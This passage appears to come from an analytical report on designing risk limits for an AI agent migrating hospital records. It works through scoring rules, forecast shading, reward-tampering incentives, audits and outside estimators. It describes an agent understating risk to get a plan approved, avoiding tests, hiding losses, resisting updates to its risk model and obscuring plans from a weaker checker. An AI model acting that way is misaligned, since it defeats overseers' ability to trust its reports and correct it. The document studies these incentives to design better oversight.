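MacKay also describes a score for rare disasters such as earthquakes, x ln q + 1 − q, where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. An earthquake lowers the score by 2.3 if the forecast was one in ten, and by 13.8 if it was one in a million. This score is also strictly proper, but a forecaster who believes 3% and reports 1% again lowers their expected score by only about 0.013, so it gives no stronger incentive for honesty than the logarithmic score.

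No finite weight entirely removes the agent's motive to understate risk. With a Brier weight of W, the agent gains by reporting 1% for any plan whose risk exceeds the limit by less than √(5/W). This margin is two percentage points when W is 12,500, one point when W is 50,000 and a fifth of a point when W is 1.25 million. A hospital that knew the agent could never gain more than 5 could compensate by lowering the limit on reported risk. If W were 200,000, the agent would understate the risk by up to half a point, so a limit of 0.5% on the reported risk would work like a limit of 1% on the believed risk.

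### What happens when only the chosen plan gets a score

Usually the hospital can score only the plan that the agent carries out. If the agent reports 3% for plan B, plan B never runs and nobody learns whether the forecast was good. The agent then compares taking plan A honestly, which is worth 10 − 0.005W, with shading its report and taking plan B, which is worth 15 − 0.0295W. A weight of just over 200 now deters shading, but mainly because the agent is penalized by almost the whole of W whenever it loses records, even if its forecast was accurate. This penalty for causing harm gives the agent a reason to hide losses.

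Every strictly proper score has this side effect, because an honest forecaster's average score is a strictly convex function of the true risk and so can't be the same for all risks. An agent scored on its own plans will therefore prefer some risks to others for the sake of its score. Under the Brier score, a plan that is certain to destroy the records scores as well as one that is certain to keep them, because the agent can forecast both perfectly.

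Scores also take a long time to reveal a shaded forecast. Suppose the true risk is 3%, and one agent reports 3% while another reports 1%. After 100 migrations, the agent reporting 1% has the better Brier score 19% of the time, and the two tie 23% of the time. By MacKay's formula for the role of luck, the expected difference between their scores reaches two standard deviations after about 1,160 migrations. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

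*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the cases in which harm occurred is bound to discredit skilful ones when events are hard to predict. If the hospital judged its agent only on migrations that lost records, an agent that always forecast a 100% risk would score best.

When the agent has to forecast a whole distribution, such as the loads on a crane, even unlimited data may not be enough to expose optimism about extremes. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that two forecasts can differ by any amount in how they treat extremes and still get almost the same expected score. For example, a forecaster can change the tail of a forecast by mixing in a tiny share of a distribution with much heavier tails, and the expected score will barely change. The problem doesn't arise for a single fixed event, such as a load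 above 3.7, so a designer should ask the agent for the probability of the named harm rather than derive it from a forecast distribution.

A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report its beliefs honestly, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate. An agent whose hypotheses all leave out the shared power supply will expect to score best by reporting 0.8%.

### Scoring a range of probabilities

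An agent that can't justify a single figure might report a range, such as 0.8% to 3%. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts like this. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, restate the result in a form that has a short proof. They require an honest report to score at least as well on average as any other report, under every probability in the agent's range. So if the probability is 3%, the report "0.8% to 3%" must score at least as well on average as the report "3%". But for an agent that is sure of 3%, the report "3%" must score strictly better on average than any other, including that range. Both requirements compare the same two averages, so no score can meet both. Singh and colleagues add that if an honest report only has to score at least as well as any other, the score must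 be the same for every forecast, which gives the agent no incentive to be honest.

The result is less of a problem for a risk limit, because the limit uses only the upper probability. Suppose the agent follows the maxmin rule and is subject to the Brier penalty. If the probability is p, its expected penalty for reporting q is q² + p(1 − 2q). For any q below 50%, this is highest when p is at the top of the agent's range, which is 3%, so the agent reports 3%. The hospital can't tell whether the agent is sure of 3% or has a range that ends there, but it rejects plan B in both cases. An agent that averages over its range would report a lower figure and might get plan B approved.

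In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) respond to the impossibility result by scoring a forecast on the decision it leads to. The user of the forecast takes the action with the best worst case under that forecast, and the score is the action's worst-case loss over the true set, meaning the set of distributions the data may come from. No forecast can then score better than the true set. For any one decision, though, there are sets for which a single distribution does equally well. Reporting the whole set has a clear advantage only if the forecaster doesn't know which decision will depend on the forecast, because every other forecast does strictly worse than the true set on some decision. They also found that the forecast with the best score can understate the expected losses, which is a serious defect in a risk estimate.

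Singh and colleagues obtain a strictly proper score by randomizing. The user announces a lottery over ways of averaging the distributions in the reported set, receives the forecast, draws one, acts on the result and gives the forecaster a share of the benefit. Any part of the set might then affect the decision, so the forecaster has a reason to report all of it correctly. But the hospital would sometimes have to act on the 0.8%, which defeats the purpose of limiting the upper probability. The method also requires a decision that responds to small changes in the forecast, whereas a yes-or-no approval treats 1.5% and 3% alike.

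*Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek, 2023) instead uses penalties that average two kinds of error: endorsing bets that turn out badly and failing to endorse bets that turn out well. A score needs something like the second kind because calibration alone doesn't penalise an uninformative forecast. Under the definition in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), an agent that always answers "between 0 and 100%" is perfectly calibrated. A risk limit also penalises that answer, by blocking every plan.

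### Keeping reward out of the risk model

Developers could instead train the risk model only to predict, so that nothing the agent earns can influence it. This removes the optimism that comes from training a world model for reward, but only if the separation is complete. Suppose training rewards the model by the logarithmic score with a weight of 1,000, plus 2 for every percentage point by which it lowers its risk estimate. If the true risk is 3%, the estimate with the highest expected reward is 2.5%. With a weight of 100 it is about 1%, and it is 3% only if the second reward is removed.

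Separation doesn't supply hypotheses that are missing from the model, and it doesn't stop the search for plans from finding those whose risk the model underestimates. The agent's actions also determine which data the model learns from, as with the agent that skipped its audits, so the developers have to separate data collection from the reward as well.

Even a well-trained model is safe only as long as the agent does not tamper with it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem with reward functions, the programs that turn events into a number for an agent to maximise. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it can do so and the change would raise its reward. Their diagrams use arrows to link causes to effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through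 the reward function to its reward, the agent has no reason to tamper with that function.

The running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change which objects it is rewarded for. An ordinary reward-maximising agent arranges to be rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The table shows four designs that avoid this, and what each would mean for a risk estimate.

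| Design | What the agent does in the grid | Equivalent for a risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the present reward function, and plan for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Protects its present risk model from retraining |
| Judge the future by the present reward function, and plan as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds | Neither resists nor seeks retraining |
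| Treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact | Goes to the user to learn it | Treats the true risk as something to learn |
| Use the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe way of acting | Works out what the user would have said, and gathers diamonds | Uses the estimate that standard tests would have produced |

Everitt and colleagues also apply the first two designs to an agent's predictive model, so these carry over most directly. The two designs give the agent different incentives in the hospital example. Suppose the agent's model puts plan B's risk at 0.8%, and the developers intend to add the shared power supply to the model tonight. An agent that plans for the change expects to refuse plan B afterward. By its current model, that would waste 5 on every job, so it has a reason to prevent the update. An agent that plans as if its model would never change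 has no such reason. It also has no reason to make its model more optimistic, because it judges every plan by the model it has now.

However, two of the conditions behind this result fail under a risk limit. Everitt and colleagues assume that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the hospital uses the model's estimate to approve plans, a lower estimate leads directly to approval, which restores the chain of arrows. The result also requires that the agent cannot gain by choosing what to observe, but under a threshold it can, as when the hospital's agent preferred not to inspect the power unit.

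Treating the truth as an unknown fact works better for risks than for rewards. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent never observes the intended reward, so designers have to specify how the user's instructions relate to it, and a mistake in that specification can mislead the agent permanently. Lost records, by contrast, are observable as long as the log works. The last design in the table transfers best to risks. If the limit uses the estimate that a fixed programme of tests would have produced, the agent can't gain by testing less. This design requires someone to run enough of those tests, or to work out reliably what they would have shown.

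All these results concern what the agent's objective gives it reason to do. They don't establish that a trained network has adopted that objective, or that the protected risk model is any good.

### Fixing the terms in advance

MacKay's department runs a forecasting competition at football tournaments. In the first one, he was leading with a few games left and switched to more cautious forecasts than he had calculated, to avoid being overtaken. He concluded that players should submit all their forecasts before the tournament starts. Similarly, an agent under a risk limit should commit to its forecasts before it knows which ones will help it.

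In practice, the designers would fix the agent's world model and the rule for updating it before the search for plans begins, and would judge each whole policy by the beliefs held at that point. The agent could still learn from what it sees, but only by that rule. It would then gain nothing from becoming more optimistic after discovering that the limit blocks plan B. Any optimism already in the model would remain, however, and an agent that can guess what jobs are coming has a reason to make its beliefs more optimistic before the model is fixed.

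A limit on the whole policy also lets the agent wipe the disks after finding out that the power unit is faulty. The designers could prevent this by adding a second, looser limit on the risk the agent estimates at each step. Suppose the whole policy must stay within 1% under the starting belief, and the agent may not take a step if it then puts the risk above 5%. An agent that finds a faulty unit must stop. But an inconclusive test that moves its estimate from 0.8% to either 0.4% or 1.2% doesn't block plan B, so taking such a test no longer halves the agent's chances of using that plan. A conclusive inspection still lowers them slightly, because it might find a fault.

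Designers can deal with what remains of that motive by making tests compulsory. Tests matter most when the agent's estimate is just below the limit, the limit rules out something the agent wants, and a plausible result would push the estimate over. The agent shouldn't choose the tests or know which runs they will cover, because it could be more careful during those runs. Some tests should include events that the agent's model treats as irrelevant, such as several disks losing power at once while the agent migrates dummy records.

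Such tests cost more when the harm is rarer. Even with a true risk of 3%, it takes 99 audits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. At 0.5 each, those audits cost about 50, which is as much as the agent gains by using plan B instead of plan A ten times.

### Who sets the model, the threshold and the radius

To set a robust risk limit, someone must choose the threshold, the model at the centre of the ambiguity set and the radius around it. An agent that controls any one of these can often offset the other two. Suppose the hospital fixes the threshold at 1%, and the agent's model puts plan B's risk at 0.8%. A radius of half a percentage point would block the plan, but if the agent can choose a radius of 0.2 points, the plan passes. If the hospital also fixes the radius at half a point, the agent can still get the plan through with a model that puts the risk at 0.5%. Banks had this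 freedom because regulators set the confidence level and the multiplier but let banks choose the models.

So outside parties should set the threshold, the model and the radius, though one party need not set all three. The hospital and its patients should set the threshold, because it expresses how much harm is acceptable. People who know the building and its wiring should provide the model. The radius should come from someone with a record of how far similar models have been wrong. None of them should earn more when plans go ahead. But if whoever sets the radius is blamed only for lost records and never for lost opportunities, they will choose one that blocks every plan.

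The outside party must also fix all three before seeing the agent's plans. Otherwise the agent can argue for a smaller radius whenever it has an attractive plan, and it may be very persuasive.

### Reading beliefs from behaviour

An auditor could try to catch a false report by watching what the agent does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer could learn from behaviour. They assume the agent chooses the best action according to a causal world model, and that the observer sees its situations, its decisions and the results, but not the model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the frequencies in the environment where the observer watches it.

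Even then, behaviour doesn't settle what the agent believes about a new environment. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit everything the observer has seen, but one favours the first treatment for these patients and the other favours the second. Their theorems give exact conditions and bounds:

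- If the observer knows exactly what will change, past behaviour sometimes rules out some decisions. This is more likely if the new conditions were already common in the data.
- If the agent learns only that something about certain variables will change, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing.
- Whether the agent believes it is treating groups fairly, in the sense that the same person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, can't be determined from its behaviour.
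- How much harm the agent believes it causes can be bounded. Harm here means that someone ends up worse off than under a default decision.

The bound on harm is fairly tight when bad outcomes are rare. Suppose plan A is the default and keeps the records 99.5% of the time, while plan B keeps them 97% of the time. A grounded agent must then believe that plan B loses records that plan A would have kept in between 2.5% and 3% of cases. The figure is 2.5% if plan B would fail in every case where plan A would, and 3% if the two would never fail together.

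But this result assumes that the agent is grounded, which is what the auditor wants to check. A grounded agent already believes that plan B loses records 3% of the time, so the result doesn't cover an agent that has lowered that estimate or left out the power supply. Bellot and colleagues also consider agents whose beliefs are only approximately right, and in one example they allow the probabilities to be off by a total of 0.1. That allowance may be reasonable for choosing between treatments, but an agent that had watched plan B fail 3% of the time could then believe the risk was anywhere from 0 to 13%.

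An auditor can do better by offering choices that depend on the belief, such as insurance against lost records, provided the agent doesn't recognise them as tests. Bellot and colleagues conclude instead that safety may depend on designing world models or inferring what they contain, because behaviour alone reveals too little.

### A weaker estimator, or one with the same blind spots

If the agent's belief cannot be accessed, a separate estimator can judge its plans. The estimator gains nothing from plan B, so it has no incentive to understate the risk. It may be much less capable than the agent, though, which matters most when the agent can keep submitting plans. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one dangerous plan in ten, with independent errors. An agent that submits 22 dangerous plans will get at least one approved about 90% of the time. The hospital can limit the number of submissions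 or run a fresh held-out test on the approved plan.

The overlap between the estimator's errors and the agent's can matter more than the number of errors the estimator makes. If an agent misses the danger in 20% of dangerous plans, an estimator that misses 30%, independently of the agent, leaves 6% that neither catches. A better estimator that misses 10% leaves the full 10% if the agent misses those plans too. A second copy of the same language model is therefore a poor check, and models from different companies may not be much better, judging by the shared mistakes of the three that forecast their success on programming tasks. A simple calculation by an electrician who knows that the disks share a power supply could help more than either.

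A weak estimator also won't understand some of the agent's plans. If it approves them, the agent has a reason to make its plans obscure. If it rejects them, the hospital loses the plans in which the agent's greater ability would have been most useful.

### What rewarding pessimism costs

Designers who expect optimism could reward the agent for erring in the other direction, for example by counting the Brier penalty three times whenever harm occurs. An agent that believes the risk is p would then do best to report

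3p / (3p + 1 − p).

For plan B, a belief of 3% becomes a report of 8.5%. For plan A, a belief of 0.5% becomes a report of 1.5%, so the 1% limit now blocks both plans. Tripling the penalty has the same effect as lowering the limit to about 0.34%, but without anyone openly deciding to lower it.

Whether tripling the penalty is worthwhile depends on the plans it blocks. Suppose the agent's estimates were right, and that it has many plans with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1%, each worth 5 more than a fallback with no risk. The tripled penalty blocks every plan with a risk between 0.34% and 1%, which is about two thirds of them. Their average risk is 0.67%, so the hospital gives up about 150 useful plans, worth 750 in total, for each loss of records it prevents. If a loss costs 400, the hospital is worse off with the tripled penalty.

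If the agent's estimates are too low by a factor of three, the same rule corrects them, and the plans it blocks have true risks between 1% and 3%. The designers would need a record of past estimates and outcomes to know which case applies. They have no such record for a harm that has never happened, so they have to decide how many useful plans they are willing to lose to guard against the agent being wrong.
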